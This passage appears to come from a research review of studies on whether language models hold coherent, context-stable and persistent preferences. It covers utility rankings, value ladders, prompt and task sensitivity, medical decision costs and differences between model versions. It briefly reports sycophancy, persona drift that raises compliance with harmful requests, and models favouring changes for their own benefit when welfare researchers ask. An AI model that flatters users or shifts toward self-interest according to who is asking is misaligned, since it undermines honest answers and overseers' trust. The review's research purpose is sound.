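Models' moral choices are less coherent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on twelve sets of short moral scenarios, which varied in severity and order of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles fitted the model's choices in 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set. GPT-5.2 did best, fitting a ranking in ten of its twelve sets. Even where a ranking fitted, the models seldom followed it decisively.

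A Thurstonian utility model treats every inconsistency as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven models with downloadable weights. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which American city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete, a cycle that no Thurstonian model can produce. Irregularities remained when the researchers examined each wording and order separately, so they did not come from mixing prompts.

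Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several preference rankings, each free of cycles, and that its answers draw on different ones. Using several rankings often predicted held-out choices better than using a single one. For the runaway car, it took one ranking to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices and nearly five to describe DeepSeek-R1 14B's. But it took about three to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices about jokes, so a model can have a single ranking on one subject and several on another.

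A model whose moral answers take several rankings to describe may not have several sets of values. Describing OLMo 3 7B's answers about the populations of American cities took nearly five rankings, although the cities have only one correct order. Patchy knowledge or changing rules of thumb can evidently produce several rankings, and may also have produced some of the moral ones. *Do large language models rank moral values?* also found little evidence that its five models were switching between several rankings.

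### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting utilities to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test of coherence. If a model has coherent values, its choices in new cases should follow predictably from its earlier ones. For example, a model that prefers A to B should, except in unusual cases, also prefer an improved version of A to B.

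To test this, they took outcomes from the 2025 list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step "ladder". In one ladder, the first step is a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes. At the fourth step, the original outcome, the person is happy for ten minutes, and at the seventh the person is happier than ever before. GPT-5.5 checked 146 ladders, and the researchers kept 100. They then tested each step against the same 30 comparison statements, twenty times per pair, in both orders.

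In one comparison statement, an alligator is saved from death. A coherent model should choose the happiness over saving the alligator at least as often at each step as at the step before. Ajayi and colleagues call a seven-step curve "strictly monotonic" if it never falls. Pairing each of the 100 ladders with each of the 30 statements gives 3,000 curves per model. In an example from the online presentation of *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose the happiness less often at the fourth step than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth.

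The study covered 16 configurations, counting a model with reasoning on and off as two. On average, 59.5 per cent of curves were strictly monotonic, with a range of 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. They could rank the kinds of happiness against each other, but their choices did not reliably follow that ranking when they compared each kind with an alligator.

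Six models appear both with reasoning, where they worked through the question in writing before answering, and without it, where they answered immediately. The last two columns of the table give the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend.

| Model | Strictly monotonic, no reasoning | Strictly monotonic, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
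| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model scored highest both with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes, and Nano with reasoning beat the full model without it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training a small model on a larger one's outputs, known as distillation, might make the small model more coherent than the larger one, but they did not test this. Unlike the GPT-5.4 models, GLM-4.5 Hybrid scored almost nine points lower with reasoning.

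### Noise, strictness and flat curves

Chance in sampling is unlikely to explain most of the falls. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes the software take the most likely continuation each time, so ten repetitions of a question usually give the same letter. A fall in the curve therefore tends to mean that the answer switched in at least one of the two orders. The switch may still reflect only a small change in probability. If a model's probability of choosing the happiness drops from 51% at one step to 49% at the next, its votes can drop from ten to none. The researchers describe a resampling check for noise but do not report its results.

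They point out that scores without reasoning ranged from 38 per cent for personal freedom to 68 per cent for life and species, and argue that noise would have affected all subjects equally. This argument is weak because noise would have a larger effect on subjects with more close calls, and the personal freedom category contained only three ladders.

The strictness of the measure explains more of the score, because a curve has six steps that should rise and fails if any one of them falls. If a model got each step right 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 61 per cent (0.92⁶) of its curves would pass. Real steps are not independent, but the calculation shows that a model can score near 60 per cent while getting most steps right.

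Two less strict measures support this reading. The first finds the closest curve that only rises or only falls and calculates how much of the variation it accounts for, which averaged 93.2 per cent. The second, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, checks for an upward trend across the seven steps and was significant in 77.2 per cent of curves. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the test treats twenty nearly identical answers as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

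The prediction test avoids that problem by keeping all twenty answers about a pair together. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a formula to 80 per cent of the pairs in each ladder, using the step number and the comparison statement, and used it to predict the rest. They then compared answers that favoured the ladder option with answers that did not. The formula had given the first kind a higher probability of favouring the ladder option 91.8 per cent of the time. When they shuffled the step numbers, the score fell to 66.4 per cent, which is still above the 50 per cent expected by chance because some comparison statements are chosen less often than others. The step number therefore helps the formula predict choices that were not used to fit it.

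Strict monotonicity is also too lenient in one respect, because a flat curve passes. A model that always chose the alligator, however happy the person was, would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves, and with reasoning it had both the highest strict score and the lowest share of upward trends. Reasoning reduced the share of upward trends for all six models in the table. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from curves becoming flat, although in the GPT-5.4 family reasoning also improved the prediction score, which flat curves alone would not explain.

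The ladders themselves may be flawed. GPT-5.5 checked, among other things, whether each step changed only the intended property. Only nine of the 146 ladders clearly passed this check and 22 clearly failed; the researchers kept the other 115 eligible as inconclusive. If a step also changes something else that matters, a fall in the curve need not be a mistake. However, the models nearly always agreed with the intended order in direct comparisons, which is evidence against this as a general explanation.

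The 2025 results and the ladders are therefore compatible. A model can rank a fall in global poverty far above a coffee mug, with hardly any cycles among outcomes so far apart, and still misorder neighbouring degrees of happiness when each is compared with an alligator. If the questions are asked the same way each time, large differences in a model's ranking seem definite enough to compare with last year's, but many small ones do not.

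### Why coherence may keep rising

In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) expect models to become more coherent, partly because of the trend with scale and partly because of what developers train models to do. The ladders and the newer utility fits make that trend less certain. The paper is mainly about states that affect a model's behaviour much as welfare affects a person's, such as frustration after repeated rejection. They predict that these states will become more stable as models acquire more coherent goals and personas.

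Some training aims directly at consistency. In one method, developers train a model to respond the same way to two prompts that differ only in an irrelevant cue, such as a hint about which answer the user would like. Another version trains the model's internal activity to match across the two prompts. Developers also train models to keep to a particular character, and to recognise which questions they can answer reliably instead of guessing. All of this could make a model's choices more coherent even if models stopped getting larger.

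Consistency training can only remove the differences that a developer has decided are irrelevant. A hint about the user's opinion is easy to judge irrelevant, but a request for a Reddit post may be a good reason to write something different. Jhaveri and colleagues note that the training can reinforce harmful traits as well as useful ones.

Jhaveri and colleagues see long tasks as another reason to expect models to become steadier. A model that works for hours will sometimes fail, and each time it must decide whether to persist, try another approach, ask for help or give up. It will do better if it can predict how it will respond to the next setback. When several models work together, each also has to be predictable to the others. Current models are not yet that steady. Jhaveri and colleagues cite evidence that personas drift during long conversations and tasks, and that models comply more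 readily with harmful requests the further they move from their default persona.

Training can also replace one set of preferences with another. Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of American citizens and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its votes. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on questions held back from training. A model could remain just as coherent after such training and still rank many outcomes differently.

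## Evidence that preferences change with the prompt, the task and the method of asking

Most of the evidence for coherent preferences comes from models that answered a direct question in a fixed format. When researchers change the wording, the task or the kind of answer they ask for, the large differences in a model's ranking usually remain, but many of the smaller ones don't.

Early results on wording were mixed. In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models' answers to political questions depended on small changes in phrasing, and on whether the model had to pick an option or could write freely. That same year Jared Moore and colleagues found large models fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, though less so on disputed subjects such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving.

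### Reversed lists and longer scales

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much presentation alone could change a model's answers. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Each question had four possible answers, such as a range from "very important" to "not at all important". The researchers varied whether the answers were listed in forward or reverse order, and whether the model replied with a number or the full text of its answer.

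On a scale from 0 to 1, differences between the fifteen countries in the surveys had a standard deviation of 0.114, and the changes in presentation often shifted a model's answers by more than that. A shift can exceed this and still be small, because neighbouring answers on a four-point scale are 0.33 apart, so the countries typically differed by only about a third of a step. Even a small shift matters, though, because reversing a list gives no reason to change an opinion.

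A second experiment looked at preferences that models show indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models judged 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. Khan and colleagues varied four things:

- whether the model compared the two letters or rated each one separately
- whether the rating scale had four, five or six points
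- whether the model took the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach
- whether it explained its reasoning before giving a rating

The table shows the effect sizes. An asterisk marks effects that would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The calculation differs between columns, so sizes are comparable only within a column.

| Cultural dimension | Comparing or rating separately | Length of scale | Role | Reasoning first |
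|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism or collectivism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence or restraint | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term or short-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity or femininity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Acceptance of hierarchy | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | 0.102* | 0.043 | 0.338* | 0.298 |

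Thirteen of the 24 effects have an asterisk, so the models' judgements shifted with some changes but not with all of them. Some of the changes also gave the model a reason to answer differently. Khan and colleagues chose the three roles because they should not lead to different views of a letter, but a hiring manager and an applicant may well want different things from one. A model that reasons first may notice something it would miss if it answered immediately. Changing the length of the scale is purely formal, and its effects were regular but small.

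### The option of no preference

Mazeika and colleagues concluded from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about every pair of eleven countries from that analysis, using two rating scales. Some countries ranked above others on a four-point scale, which forced the model to lean one way. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, the model chose "no preference" for every pair.

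The forced ranking could still be meaningful despite the neutral answers. Someone who thinks two wines are equally good may still pick the same one every time she has to choose, and her choices then show which way she leans but not how much she cares. GPT-4o might likewise have a slight preference that it doesn't express when it can give a neutral answer. Or it might have learned to say that all lives are equal whenever it can, while still favoring some lives in decisions that offer no neutral option. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, but it does show that the same model can rank lives on a four-point scale and steadily refuse to rank them when the scale has a fifth, neutral point. If a developer used four points one year and five the next, the ranking would disappear even if the model hadn't changed.

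### Changing the task

Trhlik and colleagues kept the two options the same and changed the model's task. They collected more than 1.2 million choices across five settings, from the bare question to the video script. About half the choices were between the fifty outcomes and half were between countries.

Broadly, the ranking of outcomes held. The average correlation between a model's rankings in two settings was 0.96, which sounds like near-perfect agreement but leaves room for a good deal of movement. The Spearman correlation between two rankings of n items is

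ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the number of places that each item moves. With fifty outcomes and a correlation of 0.96, the squared moves average about 17, which corresponds to a typical move of about four places. A ranking can therefore keep its best and worst outcomes far apart while the outcomes in between change places.

The ranks of 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed by more than chance would explain between at least two of the five settings. Five settings form ten pairs, so each outcome had ten opportunities to move. For any one pair, 21.9 per cent of outcomes moved significantly. The figure was 7 per cent for world events such as nuclear war, 24 per cent for human lives and 34 per cent for animals. Moves were 39 per cent larger when one of the two settings was the Reddit post.

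The rate at which the models traded one outcome for another also changed. Trhlik and colleagues measured this exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities, with "no change" fixed at zero. If averting a death has a utility of 3 in one setting and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1.5, the ratio is 2. If the utility of the money falls to 0.75 in another setting, the ratio becomes 4, even though averting a death still ranks higher. For every pair of outcomes, the researchers divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest. The median result for each model, averaged over the five models, was 2.47. For exchanges between money and human lives, it was about 1.9.

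These figures probably overstate the instability. The largest and smallest of five estimates will differ from noise alone, and the average shift between two settings was smaller, at 1.55. The ratios also depend on where zero lies. If a model merely ranked "no change" lower in a Reddit post, almost every exchange rate would shift, even those between outcomes it still weighed against each other as before.

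In the country experiment, the models compared fifteen countries, two at a time, on six questions, such as which had better vibes, cooler people or a higher life expectancy. For each question, the researchers tested whether a model's choices differed between each pair of settings, and found a difference in 37 per cent of the tests.

They compared the effect of the setting with the effects of wording and temperature on one model, Llama-3.3-70B. Its choices differed significantly in 22 of 60 tests between settings (37 per cent), 3 of 30 tests of paraphrases (10 per cent) and 8 of 150 tests of temperature (5 per cent). At their significance threshold, about 5 per cent of tests would be significant by chance, so temperature had no visible effect. Llama-3.3-70B was the most sensitive to the setting of the four models with downloadable weights, which makes the contrast look a little larger. But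 even the least sensitive of the five models, the small Llama-3.1-8B, made significantly different choices in 25 per cent of the tests between settings. The researchers made no such comparison for the exchange rates, so nobody knows how much of the 2.47 rewording alone would have produced.

### Are more capable models more sensitive?

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, was also the most sensitive to the setting by most measures.

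| Model | Country tests that differed between settings (of 60) | Outcomes that changed rank | Average move in the ranking | Median shift in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 44% | 2.7 places | 1.69× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 60% | 1.5 places | 2.15× |
| Qwen3-30B | 21 | 70% | 3.0 places | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 60% | 2.9 places | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 70% | 2.6 places | 3.68× |

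Even if capability made no difference, the most capable of five models would top such a list by chance one time in five. Claude also differs from the others in its developer and training, and it is the only one whose weights are not available to download.

Claude may have had more statistically significant shifts because it answers repeated questions more consistently, which makes a shift of a given size easier to detect. Its outcomes moved no further on average than those of Llama-3.1-8B, but a third of its moves were statistically significant, compared with 12 per cent of Llama's. In reply to the bare question, Claude chose the same country in both orders about 92 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. There may also be a real difference, since the exchange rates do not depend on significance tests and Claude's shifted most, but five models are too few to settle the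 question.

### Whose view a Reddit post expresses

A model that picks the housing crash when writing a Reddit post may be choosing what fits such a post, and its preferences may be the same as before. Similarly, a speechwriter can draft a defence of a fishing subsidy without coming to support it.

The prompts asked for an argument in that form, which makes this reading natural. The direction of the shifts also fits. Compared with their own averages, all five models favoured countries of the Global South more in video scripts, and countries of the Global North more in reply to the bare question. Their developers are American, French and Chinese, but all of the models could have learned the same thing about how video bloggers talk. Trhlik and colleagues suspect instead that each setting activates a different way of judging, acquired from different parts of the training text. Their data fit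 both explanations. They point out that preferences depend on context whatever the cause, which is enough for anyone who has to rely on the posts but doesn't establish whether a preference of the model's own has changed.

The researchers repeated the experiment with models that had to answer without first writing out any reasoning, and the broad pattern was the same. Written reasoning alone therefore did not produce the pattern. But the prompt still mentioned the Reddit post, so a model could have answered as if it were writing one.

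The second clue comes from the two factual questions, about democracy and life expectancy. Across all five models, choices on these questions were somewhat less sensitive to the setting than choices on questions of taste (31 against 40 per cent of tests). Claude showed the opposite pattern. Its choices about which country is more democratic differed between eight of the ten pairs of settings, and its choices about life expectancy between six, while no question of taste reached more than five. A setting such as a Reddit post gives a model no reason to revise its estimate of a country's life expectancy. Voicing might explain part of this, since posts contain mistakes and people argue about what counts as democratic. The task may also disturb how a model makes comparisons in general, in which case some of the apparent shifts in preference have little to do with values.

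The bare question produced the second most divergent rankings of the five settings, after the Reddit post, so it is not a neutral baseline here.

Researchers could separate voice from preference by having a model write the post for a user and then make the same choice on its own behalf, with consequences it has to act on. None of the five settings did this. Reversing the order of the answer options does rule out voicing as the explanation for a changed answer, because no kind of writing calls for a different opinion when the options are reordered. Such changes in format show that some answers are unstable, but they can't show what happens to a preference when the model switches to a different task.

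### Who asks

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on testing and safety, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. In one experiment, the model chose between two situations. In the first, Anthropic made a change the model had earlier suggested for its own benefit, such as giving it a say in its training. In the second, the model did something modestly helpful, such as saving a user several hours of work.

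The researchers asked the question plainly, or introduced themselves as Anthropic's model welfare team, or added a note that training may have taught models to undervalue their own welfare. The table shows how often each model chose the change for its own benefit.

| Model | Plain question | From the welfare team | With the note about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
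| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

One passage of the system card gives the last two figures for Mythos Preview the other way round. The order here matches the card's main result and the pattern in the other two models.

Rewording mattered much less than these introductions. Anthropic asked each question thirty times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and Mythos Preview went against its majority answer only 8 per cent of the time. The most recent models were the most consistent by this measure. Newer models may therefore have less of the instability that Khan and colleagues found in models from 2024 and early 2025, although the tests are too different to compare directly.

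The introduction from the welfare team tells the model that the people asking care about its welfare. A model inclined to please them would choose the change more often, but so would a model that had concluded the offer was serious. As with the Reddit prompts, we can't tell whether these introductions changed the model's preference or only its idea of which answer suited the situation.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview choose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600, and varied how it asked. It used a casual version of the question, a version in which other AI agents would do the tasks that weren't chosen, and questions about which task was more enjoyable or engaging. The resulting rankings had correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. The ranking by helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.48 with the ranking by preference. This lower figure isn't evidence of instability, because someone can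 think one task is more helpful and still prefer another.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

When people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, their ranking depends on how they are asked. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar differences in language models, using 5,144 situations that range from everyday dilemmas to the use of AI. For each situation, the model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them shown in both orders, and gave a free answer without seeing any of them. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When choosing between pairs, it picked a different response in all eight comparisons that included that response, and its free answer was mainly about legal options and safety.

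The study covered 35 configurations, each a model with a fixed prompt format and settings. Fifteen used base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to act as assistants, and many of these did not answer in the required form. Only 17 configurations gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. In the median configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Ten of the 17 passed all the researchers' checks for coverage and consistency across the four collections of situations.

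The researchers also asked whether a model's answers expressed the same values in each format. They used software to score the answers for ten values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, then ranked the values for each format. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. Conformity and benevolence ranked highest in the ratings, self-direction and conformity in the choices, and benevolence and security in the free answers.

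The two lower correlations are hard to interpret. Two unrelated rankings of only ten values would have a correlation of at least 0.43 about one time in ten. The main scoring software found no value in nearly half of the free answers, while another program found at least one in 97 per cent of them. Even human annotators agreed only moderately about which values a text expressed. Noisy scoring lowers a correlation whether or not the model's values differ between formats. None of the 35 configurations had enough scorable answers in all four collections to meet the researchers' standard for a shared value profile. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore treat the existence of a shared profile as unmeasured rather than disproved.

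We also shouldn't expect a model's open-ended answer to match its choice between given options exactly. A person who would rather call a lawyer than a relative might think first of calling the police if nobody suggested either. The model is less likely to be voicing a different kind of text here than in the Reddit case, since it isn't pretending to write anything. But open-ended advice has its own conventions, such as mentioning safety, and those could change which values show up.

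In a further test, the models chose between their own free answer and the responses written for the study. All 17 configurations with enough data favoured their own. The median score was 0.79, on a scale where 1 means a model always chose its own answer in both orders and −1 means it never did. A model's answers in one format are therefore related to its answers in the other, though models may simply prefer text in their own style.

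Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the value preferences that models showed in short and long answers. Five families of small models, with seven to nine billion weights, first picked an action in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. They then wrote five, ten or twenty arguments about each one, with instructions to put the values they cared about most first. The preferences inferred from the short answers correlated only weakly with those from the long ones, though training the models as assistants improved the correlation modestly. Lists of ten and twenty arguments agreed better with each other than with lists of five. The order of a model's arguments is a rough guide to its priorities, and the result may not carry over to the leading models, which are far larger.

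Large models' stated preferences also differ from their choices. Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, examined two unfinished versions of Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic. The model's stated preferences between tasks were largely consistent, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted which ones it chose. It tended to state a preference for creative and complex tasks, but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

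In Anthropic's own choice experiment, by contrast, Mythos Preview tended to choose harder tasks over easier ones, and did so more strongly than earlier models. Different sets of tasks, or changes between versions of the model, could explain the disagreement. Anyone testing whether the model's preference for harder tasks had lasted would first have to decide which of these measurements to repeat.

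### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If a model really wants an outcome, we might expect it to work harder when good work would bring that outcome about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this on seven models whose choices between outcomes fitted a single ranking well. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the two entries without seeing the prize.

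In 8,400 comparisons, excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Widening the gap in utility between the two prizes made no difference, and neither did letting models reason on the essay task. Models produced no better work when the prize was saving 1,000 lives than when the competition had no stated prize.

The models could produce better work, and the judges could recognise it. When a prompt stressed the importance of performing well, the entry won 76.8 per cent of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2 per cent. When the prize would fund something harmful, the work was worse and won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no stated prize, so the prize did have some effect. But the researchers chose these causes because developers had probably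 trained models to avoid them, so the drop in quality may be a mild form of refusal.

These results count against the idea that the fitted utilities are goals a model pursues whenever it can, but they don't show that the models had no preferences. A model may work to the same standard whatever the prize, just as a professional translator who cares about pandas may translate no better when the fee goes to a panda charity. It may also doubt that the sponsor exists. And most of the paired prizes were alike in kind, such as saving people of one religion or another, so the model might have found both worth winning.

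Preferences may carry over to some kinds of behaviour and not others. In another 2026 study, Katarina Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Giving advice is more like answering the original questions than translating is, since both require a judgement about which outcome is better.

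### Preferences in medical decisions

Whether a model tries harder for a prize is a rather indirect test of its priorities. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines decisions that a model's priorities should determine. DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5 read summaries of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. For each patient, the model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability that the patient had the illness.

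A decision-maker has to weigh three costs: a false alarm (c_FP), a missed illness (c_FN) and a deferral (c_D). If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs are

- (1 − p) × c_FP for diagnosing the illness
- p × c_FN for ruling it out
- c_D for deferring.

Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5. A decision-maker who minimises the expected penalty will rule out the illness when its probability is below 12.5 per cent, diagnose it above 50 per cent and defer in between. Someone who knew only these two thresholds could calculate the ratios between the penalties. Yamin and colleagues inferred language models' ratios from their choices in much the same way, using a statistical model that allowed for some randomness. They also asked each language model which penalties it would use.

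The table shows how often a model's decisions matched those implied by its estimated probabilities and a given set of costs. For the last column, the researchers added the model's own probability estimate to the prompt and inferred the costs again from the new decisions.

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred again, with its own probability in the prompt |
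|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit the same decisions. Even so, the stated costs matched those decisions poorly, and they often made a missed illness look worse, relative to a false alarm, than the decisions implied. A developer who asked such a model about its priorities every month would be tracking answers only loosely connected to its diagnoses.

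The last column shows a problem with inferring a model's priorities from its decisions instead. Adding the model's own probability estimate changed the inferred costs considerably, even though it gave no new evidence about the patient. In some of the medical problems, some models deferred nearly every case without the number but made more diagnoses with it, as if deferring had become more costly.

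Yamin and colleagues also gave the models the true probabilities and tried to predict how much the models' decisions would improve. Their predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements when they assumed that the costs would stay the same, and 0.75 when they used the costs inferred from the new decisions. Part of that rise is to be expected, since those costs came from the same decisions whose improvement the researchers were predicting.

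The models were not writing in another genre or playing a character here, so the Reddit explanation doesn't apply directly. But a model may take a number in the prompt as a sign that the user wants a decision based on it, and a bare case summary as a sign that caution is welcome. A model with steady priorities could respond to these signs, but so could a model that had no fixed view of how bad a deferral is until the prompt moved it towards one. The diagnoses alone don't show which happened.

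## Coherence, stability across contexts and persistence over time as separate properties

Mazeika and colleagues found that capable models' choices fit a single ranking with few cycles, while Trhlik and colleagues found that models' rankings change with the task. Both findings can be true of the same model, because its rankings can be coherent within each setting but differ between settings. We can't tell from either finding whether any of those rankings would persist a year later.

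These findings are easy to confuse because researchers use the word "stable" for several properties. Wang and colleagues ask whether models have stable preferences, then measure how strong the preferences are and how rarely they form cycles. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* sets out conditions for treating a model's utilities as stable preferences, but only for one fixed prompt. Ajayi and colleagues combine two further properties when they describe a model's character as values that are stable across situations and over time.

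### Three definitions

Let u(x, c, t) be the utility of option x in context c at time t. A model prefers x to y, in a given context at a given time, if it would choose x more than half the time. The three properties are then:

- *Coherence* in context c at time t: there are numbers u(x, c, t) such that the model prefers x to y exactly when u(x, c, t) is greater than u(y, c, t).
- *Stability across contexts* at time t: the model has the same preferences in c as in any other context c′ that gives it no new reasons. If those preferences are coherent, u(x, c, t) and u(x, c′, t) put the options in the same order.
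- *Persistence* in context c: the model has the same preferences at t as at a later time t′. If they are coherent, u(x, c, t) and u(x, c, t′) put the options in the same order.

Utilities can represent preferences only if the preferences contain no cycles, so stability and persistence need definitions that also work without utilities. Otherwise, a model with the same cyclic preferences every year could not count as having kept them.

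The definitions concern only the order of the options. Anyone who cares about exchange rates between options needs a stricter definition that also requires the sizes of the utilities to match.

It can be hard to say whether a change of context gives a model a new reason to change its answer. A model that answers "no" to a yes-or-no question is giving a negative verdict, using a particular word and usually choosing the last option listed. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, separates these by reversing each irrelevant feature in balanced pairs. Swapping the order of the options clearly gives the model no new reason to change its moral verdict. An instruction to write a Reddit post is a less clear case, since it may indicate what the user wants.

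Any of the three properties can hold without the other two. In the table, "x > y > z > x" stands for a cycle.

| Only property that holds | Bare question, this year | Reddit post, this year | Bare question, next year | Reddit post, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | x > y > z | z > y > x | y > x > z | x > z > y |
| Stability across contexts | x > y > z > x | x > y > z > x | z > y > x > z | z > y > x > z |
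| Persistence | x > y > z > x | z > y > x > z | x > y > z > x | z > y > x > z |

The model in the top row has a ranking whenever it is tested, but the ranking is different each time. The bottom-row model's choices never form a ranking, but someone who recorded them this year could predict all of next year's. This model resembles the student who, three times in a row, chose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

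### Measuring one property at a time

Psychologists measure two of these properties separately when they check a questionnaire's reliability. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between a person's scores on two occasions, and parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between scores on two differently worded versions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends checking both in language models.

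A retest measures something different in a model than in a person. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports test-retest correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for people taking a well-established personality questionnaire. People change a little in eight weeks, so these correlations give some evidence of how long a trait lasts. A researcher can also report test-retest reliability for a model after running the same prompt a hundred times in one afternoon, but unless the developer has quietly updated the model in the meantime, this measures little more than sampling noise.

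The same formula can measure different properties. Psychologists compute ipsative stability by ranking a person's values on two dates and correlating the rankings. Someone who ranks benevolence first and power last at both twenty and thirty would tend to score highly. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) applies this measure to language models, but compares simulated conversations on different topics instead of different dates. A high score there is evidence of stability across contexts, but not evidence that the model's successor would rank the values the same way.

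*Coherence can come from the conversation itself.* *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compared models' self-reports with their behavior, both within one conversation and across separate ones. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07 when the conversations were separate. For honesty it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. In a shared conversation, the model's earlier answer is part of its input, so its behavior can match that answer, much as the students who priced wine and keyboards based later prices on their first. Such matching can't explain the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found, because they sampled each choice independently.

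Testing persistence requires comparing a model across dates or versions. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), language models reviewed the same research papers with the same prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82 per cent of the main sample above the acceptance threshold, while its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 46 per cent above it. In a second run of Opus 4.6, only one paper's verdict changed. The ranking of the papers changed less than the verdicts, with a median correlation of 0.77 between different Opus versions, against 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version. Much of the change therefore seems to be in how strict the reviewer was. A verdict on a paper isn't quite a value, but a developer could not have predicted the new model's verdicts by only rerunning the old one.

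A bias can keep the same direction but change in form. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested how models treat company founders with elite backgrounds when allocating money. The models favoured these founders in all sixteen runs, which were spread over three dates. But a newer DeepSeek model no longer gave them much larger sums, and instead funded them much more often. Whether the preference persisted depends on whether it was a preference for elite founders or for giving them larger sums. Every run used the same task, so the result can't show whether the models would favour these founders in other tasks.

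### Three contexts and a cycle

Suppose a town asks a language model whether to spend a gift on a library, a playground or a bus shelter. When asked directly, the model ranks them library > playground > bus shelter. When it writes a news article, the ranking is playground > bus shelter > library, and in a Reddit post it is bus shelter > library > playground. Each ranking is complete and has no cycles, so the model is coherent in all three contexts.

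Now suppose a researcher pools the answers and lets the majority decide each pair.

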